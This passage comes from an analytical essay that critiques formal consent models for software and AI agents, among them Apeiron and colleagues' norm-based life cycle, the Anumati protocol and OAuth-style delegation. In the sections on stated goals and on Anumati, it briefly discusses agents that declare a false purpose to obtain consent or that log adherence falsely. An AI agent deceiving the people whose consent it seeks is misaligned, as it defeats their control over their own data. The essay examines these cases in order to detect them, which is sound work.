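The authorisation lifts the first prohibition because both apply to the same action, ⟨scannedPhoto, photo⟩. Storing biometric data is a different action, ⟨storedBioData, photo⟩, and nothing in N authorises it. The second prohibition therefore stays in L, and Facebook breaks it by storing the data, even though the user agreed to the scan and got the tag.

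An agent that checked each action in this way would have known to ask before storing anything. But the example already lists scanning and storing as separate actions, each with its own prohibition, so the answer follows from how the case is described. The example illustrates the notation but doesn't test whether an agent could work out from a law and a product plan that it should separate these two actions.

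The scan itself may well have been illegal without consent, although in the paper the ban on scanning represents what people expect of Facebook and only the ban on storing comes from the act. According to ITPro's *Facebook fails to throw out photo-tagging privacy lawsuit*, the act requires a company to get consent before it collects or stores biometric data, and the judge referred to a scan of face geometry made without consent. A later report in the AI Incident Database notes that the complaint alleged both collection and storage.

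The consent in the example may also fail the paper's own feasibility requirement. To recognise Ben in a new photo, software has to compare his face with something it already holds about him. If that is biometric data, Facebook couldn't have suggested the tag while keeping to the ban on storage. An agent with some knowledge of face recognition should have noticed this during the negotiation and told the user that the feature needed a stored faceprint.

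### Seven states

A consent instance is always in one of seven states. Apeiron and colleagues illustrate each of them with a variation on the Facebook case.

| State | How the consent gets there | Facebook example |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiating | The parties start to discuss norms | Facebook asks to scan the photo, both to suggest a tag and to collect biometric data |
| Deferred (final) | From negotiating, if they can't agree | The user allows only the tag, and Facebook rejects that limit |
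| Active | From negotiating, if they agree | Facebook accepts the limit |
| Unrealised (final) | From active, if the authorisation expires before the receiver acts | The user deletes the account before Facebook scans the photo |
| Renegotiate (final) | From active, if either party withdraws | The user changes a preference in the settings before the scan |
| Honoured (final) | From active, once the parties have fulfilled every norm in N and the receiver has reached the stated goal | Facebook scans the photo, suggests a tag and stores no biometric data |
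| Violated (final) | From active, if a party breaks at least one norm in N | Facebook scans the photo but doesn't suggest a tag |

Unsolicited consent skips the negotiation, because the owner of the resource simply puts the norms in place.

"Deferred" and "renegotiate" are both final states, although the first name suggests that the matter is on hold and the second that talks are under way. If Facebook asks again, that is a new consent instance. After a deferral, L hasn't changed, so Facebook still may not scan the photo.

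Whether a consent counts as honoured depends on the norms in N and not on the rest of L. If N contains only the authorisation and the commitment above, Facebook could suggest a tag, illegally store the faceprint and still count as having honoured the consent. The paper's variations avoid this by making the absence of biometric collection part of the stated goal, suggestTag ∧ ¬collectBioData. If somebody omits this condition, an agent that reports only the state of each consent to its user would give false reassurance.

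Honouring a consent also ends it, so once Facebook has scanned one photo and made one suggestion, it needs a new consent for the next photo, unless the modeller treats the user's whole collection as a single resource.

In this model, either party can withdraw from an active consent, because both must agree to it for as long as it lasts. Ben should have this power, but it gives Alice too much freedom. Suppose she has promised to fill the tank before she returns the car. She could move house on Saturday and withdraw on Sunday morning, and her promise would disappear with the rest of N. Ordinarily a promise binds the person who made it until the other person releases them. If Ben withdraws while Alice is on the motorway, she is immediately forbidden to drive his car, and no remaining norm requires her to bring it back. The eFLINT version of Maya's garden had the same problem with Leo at the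 barbecue.

Running the life cycle through a model checker, a program that explores every sequence of states a design allows, might have exposed some of these problems. Kadaboina did this for a 2026 proposal on consent between software agents, writing its life cycle in the specification language TLA+ and verifying nine properties. Seven specify what must never happen, and two specify what must eventually happen. However, a model checker finds only violations of properties that someone has specified, so those would have to include "a receiver can't escape its promises by withdrawing".

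Apeiron and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't integrated the model into a working multi-agent system or carried out user studies. A Utrecht master's thesis, *Operationalizing Consent as an Abstraction for Responsible Autonomy in Sociotechnical Systems*, took up the first task by simulating the model with three kinds of agent that differ in how sensitive they are to consent. The thesis also investigated whether large language models could reason with the model. Simulations can show how agents behave when they follow the model, but finding out whether people see the result as consent requires asking them. Yolum (2026), one of the model's authors, writes in *Operationalizing Responsible Autonomy in Human-AI Collaboration* that there has been little formal work on how consent works and even less on what people expect of it.

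### When the resource is a person

The assumption that every resource has one owner causes problems even in the Facebook example. The photo belongs to the user, and biometric data appears only as something Facebook gets from the photo. If Alice uploads a picture of Ben, the model has Facebook ask Alice for consent to scan Ben's face. Yet the paper says that the Illinois act gives people sovereignty over their own biometric data, so Facebook should ask Ben. A modeller could list Ben's face data as a separate resource that Ben owns. But an action ⟨p, r⟩ can include only one resource, so the modeller would also have to split the scan into two actions, one on Alice's photo and one on Ben's face data. The paper leaves group-owned resources for future work.

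The stated goal is also very simple. It is a true-or-false proposition, such as suggestTag, and does not distinguish a tag that only Ben's friends can see from one that his employer can see. The Data Privacy Vocabulary can describe purposes in more detail because it arranges them in a hierarchy. Goals without an end point also fit badly, because the receiver has to make the goal true. For example, if Ben lets a care robot into his flat to keep his grandmother company, it is unclear when the robot has achieved that goal.

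Bodies are the hardest case. The model represents a robot nurse lifting Ben's arm as ⟨armRaised, body⟩, just as it represents Alice driving a car as ⟨carDriven, car⟩. *Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes a more precise format for robots, with fields for the permitted types of action, the rooms or body parts they may involve, a time window and a list of exclusions. Ben could allow the robot to touch his arm until noon but never his neck. However, the format has no field for the purpose or for what the robot owes him. Apeiron and colleagues' model could also exclude the neck, through a prohibition in N, but only if the modeller thought to add it.

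Angela Sun (2025) argues in *Can Consent be Irrevocable?* that consent to touch a body may follow different rules from consent to use property. Sun discusses a woman named Jessica, who planned to swing into a canyon on a rope and told her boyfriend earlier that day to push her if she couldn't jump. At the edge she was terrified and repeatedly told him not to, but he pushed her anyway. Afterwards she was glad that he had. Sun thinks he still wronged her, because people can always revoke consent that concerns their bodies, even if they meant to bind themselves in advance. By contrast, someone who gives a present can't simply take it back.

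The 2025 model handles Jessica's case well. Her plea ends her consent because it is an outward act, so her boyfriend may no longer push her. But the same rule would let Ben reclaim a birthday present, unless the modeller treats a gift as a change of owner rather than as consent.

The two kinds of consent may also need different standards of evidence. Dougherty has argued that a surgeon may ignore a patient who agreed to an operation without anaesthetic and then begs the surgeon to stop, because pain and fear have distorted the patient's judgement. Sun disagrees because she considers pain and fear legitimate reasons to revoke consent. She also points out that carrying on against someone's will is a serious wrong, while stopping needlessly is not a wrong of that kind. So consent should be hard to give and easy to revoke. The model requires a stated withdrawal, which is fine for a car because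 Alice can wait for a message. But a robot with its hands on a patient should stop if the patient flinches or goes rigid, even without a stated withdrawal.

The compulsory commitment then works against the patient. If a massage robot stops halfway because Ben winced, it hasn't reached its stated goal, so it has broken its commitment and the consent counts as violated. An agent built to avoid violations would therefore have a reason to finish the massage. A designer could remove that reason by ending the commitment at any sign of discomfort, or by omitting the commitment whenever the resource is a body.

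The model doesn't account for feelings. An action that affects nobody's resources needs no consent, so a companion robot may bring up Ben's dead brother at dinner unless Ben has restricted that information. Singh's broader principle is that anyone an action might harm should ideally consent to it, so the robot would have to ask Ben first. But asking whether he minds talking about his brother would itself raise the subject.

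## How does an agent use such a model to decide whether to act?

Apeiron and colleagues add four short algorithms to their model. One identifies whose consent an agent needs, another requests it, a third combines the results of the first two into a yes or no, and the last monitors each active consent until it ends. Nine use cases, all variations on the Facebook photo-tagging case, show what the algorithms should do.

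### From a planned action to an answer

The owner check takes an action, such as scanning a photo, and looks up who owns the resource. If the agent owns it or already has the owner's authorisation for that action, the check returns the agent itself, which means the agent needs nobody's consent. Otherwise it returns the owner. For example, the check returns the user both when she wants to delete her own account and when Facebook wants to scan her photo, so she can delete the account but Facebook has to ask her before scanning.

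The request creates a consent instance with an empty set of norms and puts it in the negotiating state. Facebook has to state its goal. The `negotiate` function then returns the agreed norms, whether the negotiation succeeded, and the goal, which the parties may have revised.

The decision procedure runs both steps. If the parties agree, it adds their norms to L, the norms in force, and returns True; otherwise it returns False. The table traces a successful request and a failed one, in which Facebook insists on collecting biometric data.

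| Step | Facebook accepts the user's limit | Facebook rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Owner of the photo | User | User |
| Existing authorisation? | No | No |
| Stated goal | suggestTag ∧ collectBioData | suggestTag ∧ collectBioData |
| Instance before the talks | Negotiating, N = ∅ | Negotiating, N = ∅ |
| Result of `negotiate` | Success, N = {AU, CO} | Failure |
| Goal afterwards | suggestTag ∧ ¬collectBioData | Unchanged |
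| New state | Active | Deferred, N = ∅ |
| Effect on L | Facebook may scan the photo | None |
| Answer | True | False |

A user who simply said no would also end up in the right-hand column.

A result of true means only that Facebook has consent for this one action. If its plan also includes storing biometric data, it has to run the decision procedure again for that step, and the owner check will send it back to the user.

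### Following a consent to its end

The monitor compares every active consent with S, the current state of the system, which specifies which propositions are true. It applies four tests in a fixed order and stops at the first one that succeeds:

1. The authorisation has expired and the receiver never acted (unrealised).
2. Somebody has violated a norm in N (violated).
3. The parties have satisfied every norm in N (honoured).
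4. One of the parties has stated a withdrawal (renegotiate).

If none of them succeeds, the consent stays active. Here are four ways in which the successful request above could end.

| | Expiry | Violation | Withdrawal | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happens | The user deletes her account before the scan | Facebook scans but suggests no tag | The user changes her settings before the scan | Facebook scans and suggests a tag |
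| deletedAccount | True | False | False | False |
| scannedPhoto | False | True | False | True |
| suggestTag | False | False | False | True |
| Withdrawal stated | False | False | True | False |
| Test that succeeds | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Final state | Unrealised | Violated | Renegotiate | Honoured |

### Problems in the printed algorithms

Apeiron and colleagues don't discuss the following problems, which appear when one steps through the printed pseudocode with values like those in the tables. Most have fairly small fixes, although one fix creates a new problem.

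The owner check looks for an authorisation but doesn't test whether its condition holds. Suppose the user agrees that Facebook may scan a photo once she has uploaded it, but the photo is still only on her phone, which the app can read. The check finds the authorisation and reports that Facebook needs no further consent. It can't test the condition because its inputs are the agent, the action, the norms and the list of agents, but not S. The decision doesn't test the condition either, and returns True as soon as the negotiation succeeds. If Facebook then scans the photo, the monitor can report a violation only afterwards.

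This can be fixed by supplying S and testing the condition. The check then needs a third answer, "wait", because asking the user again is pointless when she has already agreed and only the upload is missing.

The check also ignores the goal. Suppose Ben has lent Alice his car so that she can move house, and she asks her software agent whether she may use the car to earn money as a taxi driver. The owner, the receiver and the action are the same, so the check finds Ben's authorisation and permits the use. This violates the paper's requirement that each consent be for a particular goal. The check should read the goal from the consent instance, because the authorisation has no field for it.

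Requiring the two goals to be identical would be too strict. Facebook agreed to suggest a tag *and* collect no biometric data, so a later check for "suggest a tag" would fail. It would be enough that the agreed goal logically implies the present one. Unsolicited consent would need an exception because it may have no stated goal. A repaired check might look like this:

```
find an active consent for this receiver and action
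    whose agreed goal implies the present goal
if there is none                   → no consent
if it has expired, or if either
    party has withdrawn            → no consent
if its condition is not yet true   → wait
otherwise                          → consent
```

The agent tests for withdrawal because withdrawn norms stay in L until the monitor next runs. If the user withdraws consent in her settings at noon and the monitor runs at midnight, the original check would let Facebook scan her photo until then.

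Commitments in the paper have no deadlines, and one counts as violated in any state where its antecedent is true and its goal is not. In the successful case, Facebook scans the photo and suggests a tag perhaps a second later. If the monitor runs during that second, it finds the same values as in the violation column. "Violated" is a final state, so the later tag cannot change the result. Alice likewise breaks her commitment as soon as she drives off, because the house hasn't been moved yet.

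The commitment needs a deadline d, making it ⟨R, G, p, g_R, d⟩. It is violated only if d passes after p and the goal is still false. A single time window for the whole consent, like the one in *Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems*, wouldn't be enough, because Alice's permission to drive may end on Sunday night while she has until Monday to finish unpacking.

The paper's prose and formula give different conditions for when a receiver violates an authorisation. In the prose, the receiver violates it by acting before the condition is met or after the authorisation has expired. The formula requires only that the condition be unmet or the authorisation expired, whether or not the receiver has acted. A program that used the formula would mark the consent as violated while the photo was still on the user's phone, even if Facebook had done nothing.

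Adding the action to the formula wouldn't be enough. Actions in this model make propositions true and never make them false again, so carDriven stays true once Alice has driven. On Monday, S contains both carDriven and weekendOver whether she drove on Saturday, with permission, or on Monday, without it.

The monitor therefore needs a log of actions. Kadaboina's proposal for consent between software agents includes one, in which the agent records for every action the policy clause it evaluated, its decision and its reasoning in natural language. For Ben and Alice, it would be enough to record the action, the time and whether the condition held at that moment. A log would also help with repeated consent. Without one, if the user lets Facebook scan the same photo again next month, scannedPhoto and suggestTag are already true, and the monitor could declare the new consent honoured before Facebook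 has done anything.

The honoured state depends on a function called `sat`, which the paper doesn't define. If a programmer treats a commitment as an ordinary "if ... then" statement, it is satisfied whenever the "if" part is false. A new consent could then count as honoured before Facebook scans anything, and the test for the user's withdrawal in the table would never run.

A workable definition would treat a commitment as satisfied once its antecedent and goal have both come true by the deadline, and an authorisation as satisfied once the receiver has acted within its terms. Alice complies with a prohibition whenever she isn't parked outside the old house, but she satisfies it only when she returns the car. The loan would therefore stay active until then, even if she finished moving on Saturday, which seems right since she still has the car.

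The renegotiated goal rules out collecting biometric data, but `sat` applies only to the norms in N, so the monitor never tests that part of the goal. Copying the goal into the commitment would fix this, and the paper's general definition of a commitment already requires it.

To run the example, a programmer would still have to add a rule that storing biometric data counts as collecting it, and an action for suggesting a tag. Storing data makes storedBioData true, but nothing in the example links that to collectBioData, and none of Facebook's three listed actions makes suggestTag true.

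Suppose the user withdraws consent after the scan but before the tag, so Facebook does not add the tag. The monitor tests for violations first, detects a scan without a tag, and marks the consent as violated, even though Facebook was complying with the withdrawal.

It would be better to fix this by recording the times of the violation and the withdrawal and letting the earlier one determine the state. If the model simply tested for withdrawal first, Facebook could break the terms at nine, withdraw at ten and leave no violation on record.

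Deadlines complicate this further. The last section raised the worry that Alice could promise to fill the tank, then withdraw on Sunday morning to escape the promise. The monitor as printed would probably mark her promise as broken, but for the wrong reason, because it does so as soon as she drives without a full tank. If the promise had a proper deadline of Sunday night, her withdrawal would come before the deadline and remove the promise along with the rest of N.

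So the monitor also needs a record of who withdrew, which the proposition for a stated withdrawal doesn't include. A receiver who withdraws should lose the permission but keep any duties that have already come into force. If Ben withdraws instead, Alice should no longer have to finish the move, which she can't do without the car, but she may still have to fill the tank.

The model allows any form of negotiation, so any yes activates the consent, including one from a nine-year-old or from a user whose employer is threatening to fire her.

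Software can't observe most of what makes consent valid, as the discussion of Singh's nine criteria showed. The smallest useful repair is to add a test between agreement and activation. It could check the user's age in reliable records, confirm that the yes came from her and not from a box Facebook had ticked in advance, and refer doubtful cases to a person. The life cycle should also have an eighth state, "void", for consent that turns out never to have been valid. If the user later proves that someone threatened her, neither "renegotiate" nor "violated" would fit, because the first implies that the earlier scan was permissible and the second requires a broken norm in N.

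The algorithm stores an agreement in L but doesn't store a refusal when negotiation fails, so Facebook will ask again if it runs the algorithm a minute later. An agent could therefore wear the user down while following the algorithm. Keeping deferred instances, with a minimum wait before the next request, would prevent this.

Two of the remaining details could cause programming errors. The model allows actions that affect no resource, but the owner check doesn't cover them. It should report that no consent is necessary. The formal definition also lists the consent giver first and the receiver second, while the request algorithm reverses them. A program that mixed the two orders would record Facebook as having consented to something the user wants to do.

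### When the stated goal isn't the real one

Before asking for consent, the agent runs a function called `determineStatedGoal`. It takes the agent's real goal, the action and the consent giver, and returns the goal the agent will state. Apeiron and colleagues include it because agents may state a goal other than their real one. Since the consent giver is an input, an agent could state different goals to different givers.

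Suppose Facebook wants faces for training a recognition system but tells the user only that it wants to suggest a tag. The user agrees. Facebook scans the photo, suggests the tag and also uses the scan for training. The monitor reports that Facebook has honoured the consent. It cannot detect the real goal because the consent instance stores only the stated one.

The paper claims that the model can identify insincere consent and deception and determine who is culpable. However, none of the nine use cases includes an agent known to be insincere. The violation case comes closest, since Facebook may have scanned the photo without intending to suggest a tag, but a server crash would produce the same values. The model does record a stated goal, which people can later compare with what the receiver did. This comparison provides useful evidence of deception but is far from sufficient to detect it.

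An auditor with access to Facebook's agent could do more, because the pseudocode keeps the real and stated goals in separate variables and the agent could log both. This works if the agent has an explicit goal and its owner agrees to the logging, but a company planning to deceive people probably wouldn't agree. An agent built on a language model may have no goal variable, only a written account of its reasoning, which may be wrong. Kadaboina lists a similar limitation of his own records, which rely on agents attesting to their own behaviour.

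Someone without access would have to infer the goal from behaviour, by checking which steps the stated goal requires. Suggesting a tag requires scanning the photo, but not sending it to a team that trains other products. They would need records of everything Facebook does with the photo, and a step that looks unnecessary may have an innocent explanation, such as a backup.

A difference between the two goals isn't always deception either. Alice may tell Ben that she is moving house without telling him that she is leaving her husband. What she says is true, and she doesn't owe him the rest. A detector should look for hidden goals that would have changed the giver's answer, but it can't identify them unless the giver has said what they are. If Ben's agent had added "no commercial use" to N, Alice would commit an ordinary violation as soon as she carried out her secret plan to drive a taxi, and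 nobody would need to prove what she intended when she asked.

### Who answers for a violation?

The monitor marks a consent as violated if somebody has broken at least one norm, but it doesn't record which norm or who broke it. A program could easily record both. It is harder to find out why the violation happened and how much blame anyone deserves.

Apeiron and colleagues leave this to future work. They point to five accountability rules that the computer scientist Matteo Baldoni and colleagues published in 2023, and consider two of them, the Alert and Treatment rules, useful for assigning blame after a consent violation. Both would first have to be adapted to the consent model.

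Baldoni and four co-authors explain their general approach in a workshop paper in Yazdanpanah, Ajmeri and colleagues' *Proceedings of the Fourth International Workshop on Citizen-Centric Multiagent Systems 2026* (2026). In this approach, accountability is a relationship between an account taker, who is entitled to ask what happened, and an account giver, who is obliged to answer. An account is structured information about actions and the conditions in which they took place, whereas an explanation interprets that information for a particular audience.

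In their example, a service sends shared vehicles to passengers on request, and one passenger asks for a ride but doesn't get one. "No vehicle was available" may be correct, but she can't tell from it whether the cause was her own requirements, a policy or a breakdown. The dispatch agent may not know either, because each agent sees only part of the system. So it requests accounts from the agents that run the vehicles and those that represent the local authority's policies. It might then report that only accessible vehicles were suitable, that a fault had delayed one of them, and that the others had gone to passengers with higher priority.

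The same method could help the Facebook user whose tag never appeared. Facebook's agent could ask the services that scan photos and store data for accounts of what they did. These accounts might show whether the software crashed or Facebook scanned the photo for something else, two cases that the monitor can't tell apart.

Singh's notation can express a duty to provide such an account. With vio(CO) for the violation of Facebook's commitment, the new commitment is

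⟨Facebook, User, vio(CO), accountGiven⟩

However, the commitment has to belong to the norms of the wider system, not only to N. The first violation ends the consent, and the monitor examines only active consents, so if the commitment were only in N, the monitor would stop checking just when the new duty came into force.

Even with an account, someone still has to decide what follows from the facts. Baldoni and colleagues are mainly interested in learning from failures, and in their view accountability extends beyond blame. The party giving the account is also often the one with the most to hide. Asking several agents for accounts makes a lie harder to maintain if those agents are independent, but Facebook would control both the scanning service and the storage service.

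Apeiron asks in her doctoral plan what levels of severity a consent violation can have and how to determine them, since the appropriate sanction depends on the severity. She suggests considering the violator's intention and choice of actions. The model currently has only one level, so if N contains the relevant norms, it classifies both a forgotten tag and a secretly sold faceprint as "violated".

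Two scales might work better than one, following Alexander's distinction between wrongdoing and culpability. One would measure what the user lost, and the other what Facebook knew or intended. An accidental leak of a million faceprints would score high on the first and low on the second, while a deliberate but harmless extra scan would score low on the first and high on the second. A single scale could give both similar scores, even though the leak calls for compensation and the scan for a penalty.

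Apeiron also asks whether a system for determining culpability would make the whole arrangement of people and agents seem more responsible. It may well, but confident verdicts could reassure people even when wrong. A test should therefore also compare the verdicts with the judgements of people who know the facts.

### What has anyone tested?

The Utrecht master's thesis *Operationalizing Consent as an Abstraction for Responsible Autonomy in Sociotechnical Systems* is the most direct test of the model so far. It simulates resource sharing to examine how different degrees of sensitivity to consent affect the whole system and each of three agent personas. According to its abstract, the thesis also demonstrates language models' ability to "internalize and reason about the consent model". The abstract gives no figures for the simulations or the work on language models.

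Before an agent in such a simulation can run the monitor, somebody has to fill the gaps described above by defining `sat`, deciding how long a commitment may remain open and writing a negotiation procedure. A simulation in which every commitment is due at once would record many more violations than one with generous deadlines, even if the agents behaved identically. A comparison between personas is therefore informative only if it holds up when these choices change. In addition, a language model that correctly explains when it needs consent may still fail to ask for it in the middle of a long task.

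Apeiron's first planned study would test the model on people by comparing its outcomes with those a human participant in the interaction expects. Utrecht University's list of her publications, *A.S. (Anastasia) Apeiron*, showed no such study in March 2026. In June, a bibliography page, *Anastasia Sophia Apeiron*, listed only the two papers on consent and one on a storytelling dataset, all from 2025. A study may be under way or awaiting publication.

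If the model matched people's expectations, that would be good evidence that it is understandable. It would be weaker evidence that the model protects anyone, because Sommers's participants readily judged that people who had been deceived had consented.

Other researchers have run user studies of how people give AI agents permission, though not with this model. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) recruited 16 people for sessions of about an hour. Six of the nine tasks compared a new consent interface, Con-Leash, with a baseline. Each participant did three of these tasks with each interface, and the researchers varied the order and assignment of tasks. Four of the six, which the paper calls "bound escalation" tasks, tested how people respond when an agent's requests expand. Comparing each person with themselves makes good use of a small sample, but one of the researchers moderated every session by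 video, which may have made participants more careful than they would be alone.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) used a larger online sample of 113 US residents, none of whom worked in the software industry. Each used one of three permission interfaces during a simulated day in which an assistant took 18 actions. The researchers first assigned participants to interfaces at random, but later recruited more people for the policy-writing condition alone. Differences between that group and the others could therefore partly reflect who signed up later.

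A similar simulated day could test the consent model on cases where its results look doubtful. A participant could let an assistant scan her photos to suggest tags, then withdraw consent before the first tag appears. If the assistant stops, the monitor as printed reports a violation. The researchers could ask her whether she agrees that this is a violation, and whether her answer changes if the assistant finishes the job instead.

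## What happens to consent when agents delegate tasks?

Suppose Alice lets her software assistant send invitations to a project meeting and pass that permission on to other agents. The assistant passes it to Ben's agent, Ben's agent passes it to Carol's, and Carol's agent invites Dan, whom Alice can't stand. Starting from a case like this, Apeiron asks where one consent ends and another begins.

In the 2025 model that she developed with colleagues, a consent instance has a single receiver, which suggests that a new consent begins each time the permission reaches another agent. Alice is presumably still the giver, because it is her meeting and the agents are using a power that she gave them.

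Whether Alice has waived her right to decide who attends depends on what she said, but a sensible default is that she hasn't, because people who let someone else use a power don't normally give it up themselves. If she set no limits, Carol's agent didn't wrong her by inviting Dan, but Alice can still cancel his invitation. If she told her assistant to invite only people working on the project, and Dan isn't one of them, the invitation goes beyond her consent, even if nobody told Carol's agent about the condition.

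### What an access token leaves out

Many apps use the OAuth 2.0 protocol to request access to a user's data, such as their calendar. The user approves a list of permissions, called scopes, and the app receives a token to present with each request. The service can use the token to check whether the app may use a particular function.

Kadaboina points out that scopes are fixed yes-or-no entries, whereas terms of use depend on circumstances and change over time. A data-analysis service can use a scope to let Alice's assistant analyse a dataset, but the scope doesn't specify whether the assistant may keep the results, combine them with other people's data or share them with a third agent, or whether it must tell Alice before making an expensive request.

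According to *AI Identity* (2026), OAuth assumes that a person is present to consent and that permission passes only once, from the user to one app. Without changes to the protocol, an agent may reuse its user's token, so the service can't tell whether it is dealing with the user or the agent. The paper found no widely deployed token format that includes a chain of delegations others can verify.

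*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro et al., 2025) proposes an extension with three tokens. An ID token identifies Alice, and an agent-ID token describes her assistant, including its known limitations. Alice signs a delegation token that refers to the other two and specifies what the assistant may do and when the permission expires. A service that receives all three can verify that the assistant acts for Alice and has her permission for the task.

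Users can write an agent's limits in ordinary language. In one example, a user lets an agent read and write the folders for a project but not the financial ones. A language model translates the limits into access rules, and the user checks them. South and colleagues prefer rules about resources to rules about tasks, because ordinary software can enforce "read-only" without interpreting it.

The paper applies the same idea to delegation. A project-management agent asks an accounting agent for figures and passes on the user's limits. The accounting agent replies with its interpretation of those limits, such as read-only access to two columns of one dataset, and either the user or the project-management agent approves it. This could expose a misunderstanding before anyone opens the data. But if the project-management agent gives the approval, the user may never see what it agreed to. The paper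 doesn't test how reliably language models translate people's limits.

A related proposal, *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), requires that no agent pass on more permission than it has. This would stop Carol's agent from deleting the meeting, but it wouldn't keep Dan out, because the permission to "invite people to this meeting" covers him no matter how many agents have passed it on. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) includes delegation with a maximum number of steps. Alice could use this limit to stop the permission at Ben's agent, but Ben's agent could still invite Dan. She needs a way to attach her condition about guests to the permission itself.

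### Terms that an agent accepts clause by clause

Kadaboina's proposal, Anumati, adds terms of use to two existing protocols. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets agents find and call one another, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools and data. Anumati, whose name is Sanskrit for "consent", uses three kinds of document:

- A **policy document** contains the terms of the agent that provides a service. Each clause is a permission, a prohibition or an obligation, and can use terms from ODRL. The document has a version number and a hash, a digital fingerprint that shows whether anyone has changed the text. If the meaning of a clause changes, the clause gets a new identifier.
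- A **consent record** contains the calling agent's response. For every clause, the agent must state whether it understands the clause and whether it disputes it. The record ends with a decision to accept, reject or accept conditionally, and links to the previous record between the same two agents.
- An **adherence event** is the log entry for each action described in the last section. The agent writes it before acting, and can decide to permit, deny or escalate.

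The consent record is proof of acceptance, like the record of a click on "agree" but more detailed. Kadaboina also wants proof of adherence, which is evidence that the agent consulted the relevant clause each time it acted. Software can do this, although people can't realistically reread the terms of service before every click.

Kadaboina built a demonstration in which a marketing agent calls a data-analysis agent. The terms limit how long the marketing agent may keep session data and forbid it from combining the data for behavioural profiling or passing it to third parties. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash reads the clauses, and the marketing agent accepts all three. When the marketing agent plans a request for behavioural profiling, the adherence check blocks the request, but it allows a second one, for statistical analysis.

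This shows that the pieces work together, but the check relies on the marketing agent's declared purpose. If the agent had profiled customers but declared its purpose as "statistical analysis", it would probably have got its results. Gemini might also read the same clause differently on another run, so for real deployments Kadaboina recommends a more predictable method of interpreting the terms.

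An agent can also accept part of a policy. Each of a service's skills, such as `analyse_dataset`, lists the clauses that govern it. If the calling agent disputes the clause on combining data, the service must block the skills governed by that clause but can still offer the others. This improves on the 2025 model, in which the negotiation succeeds or fails as a whole. An assistant halfway through a long job could continue with the undisputed parts while someone asks Alice about the rest.

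Consent in Anumati also depends on which software gave it. The record includes a fingerprint of the calling agent's language model, tools and settings. If any of these changes, the agent has to consent again, because a different model might interpret "combine" differently. Kadaboina admits it isn't clear how large a change should require new consent, since a small edit to the agent's instructions may not change how it reads a policy.

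The name "consent record" is slightly misleading, because the record contains what the consent *receiver* accepted in return for access. The service is the consent giver in Apeiron's terms, since it owns the resource and lets another agent use it. The record has no role for the customers whose data the agents analyse. The linked records, which Kadaboina calls a "consent chain", are successive agreements between the same two agents, and the core protocol has no rule for passing a clause on to the next pair. Alice could publish a policy that restricts the guest list, and her assistant could require Ben's agent to accept it, but the policy would need an extra clause obliging Ben's agent to impose the same terms on Carol's agent.

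### What the model checker checked

The life cycle of an Anumati consent has seven states. Two agents start in *Idle* and move to *PolicyFetched* when the caller has the terms. An optional extension adds *GovernanceReview*. The caller's decision then leads to *Accepted*, *Conditional* or *Rejected*. If the terms or the calling agent later change, the consent becomes *Stale* and the caller must decide again.

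These are the nine properties that Kadaboina checked in TLA+, with a model checker called TLC:

| Property | Number |
|---|---|
| No agent uses a skill unless the chain contains a full or conditional acceptance | 1 |
| Agents only add records and never delete them | 1 |
| Every adherence event refers to an existing consent record | 1 |
| Before each use of a skill, the agent has permitted the action under at least one undisputed clause | 1 |
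| A check against a disputed clause never ends in "permit" | 2 |
| No agent uses a skill after its fingerprint has changed, until it consents again | 1 |
| Stale consent eventually leads to a new consent record | 1 |
| A change to the calling agent eventually leads to a new consent | 1 |

TLC found no violation in any reachable state with up to three policy changes, two changes to the calling agent and four adherence events per consent. Kadaboina states that this isn't a proof for larger numbers, but it is still decent evidence, because mistakes in such designs often appear in small cases.

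But some of the properties are weaker than they look. Suppose a skill falls under one clause about storage and another about combining data. An agent could permit the action under the storage clause, deny it under the other, and still satisfy the fourth row. An old acceptance would satisfy the first row even if the agent had since rejected the terms. Anumati's written rules are stricter and would probably prevent both problems, but the properties don't test for them. None of the properties forbids a call under outdated terms, either.

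There is also no state for withdrawal. An agent must renew its consent when the policy, the agent or its principal changes, but not when Alice changes her mind.

No model check can show that the records are true. An agent can record that it understood a prohibition and then ignore it. Kadaboina describes the agent's understanding as "verified" when comparing acceptance and adherence, but concedes in the discussion of limitations that this is the agent's own statement. The fingerprint is self-reported too. The service can refuse a request, but it can't see what the caller does with the results afterwards, including the storage and sharing that two of the three clauses in the demonstration cover.

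Kadaboina argues that even a false record has some value, because an agent that acknowledged a prohibition and then broke it has shown bad faith. Evidence of bad faith could help in a dispute, but only if someone discovers the breach another way.

### When an agent's yes binds its user

Kadaboina considers the problem urgent because American law lets software make contracts for people. The usual basis is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model law that the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws approved in 1999. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Under section 14, as it appears in the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *325L.14 Automated Transactions*, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew what the agents were doing or reviewed the terms.

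The drafters regarded an electronic agent as a tool whose user is generally responsible for the results. They also foresaw that programs might learn from experience and rewrite their own instructions, and left the courts to adapt the definition.

According to Kadaboina, a person is therefore bound by new terms that their agent has never evaluated. This goes further than section 14 of UETA, which removes the objection that no human looked at the contract but leaves the contract's terms to other law. If a company changes its terms overnight and Alice's assistant keeps using the service, the change could bind her, but ordinary contract law has to settle whether it does.

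A person can be bound by an agent's action without having consented to it. South and colleagues describe the doctrine of apparent authority, under which people can be responsible for what their agent does if a reasonable outsider would think they had authorised it. If Alice's assistant books a $2,000 venue against her instructions, she may have to pay even though she never agreed. The doctrine protects the venue, which had no way to know about her instructions. A software agent that inferred Alice's consent from the bill would be mistaken, and it might book the same venue again next month.

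### How consent degrades between robots

*Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems*, by Mehmet Haklidir, is about robots that delegate physical tasks. In one scenario, a resident tells a household robot to keep the house tidy. The robot asks a second one to clean the kitchen, and that robot and a third are about to throw out expired food. Each step is a fairly reasonable interpretation of the one before, but the resident never agreed to let robots dispose of their belongings.

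Haklidir's format for consent, mentioned earlier for its limits on touching a patient, is a tuple, ⟨H, A, S, T, E, P⟩. Besides the actions (A), places or body parts (S), time window (T) and exclusions (E), it names the human who consents (H) and has a value for delegation, P, which is 1 if a robot may pass the consent on and 0 if it may not. Ben's consent to a robot nurse might be

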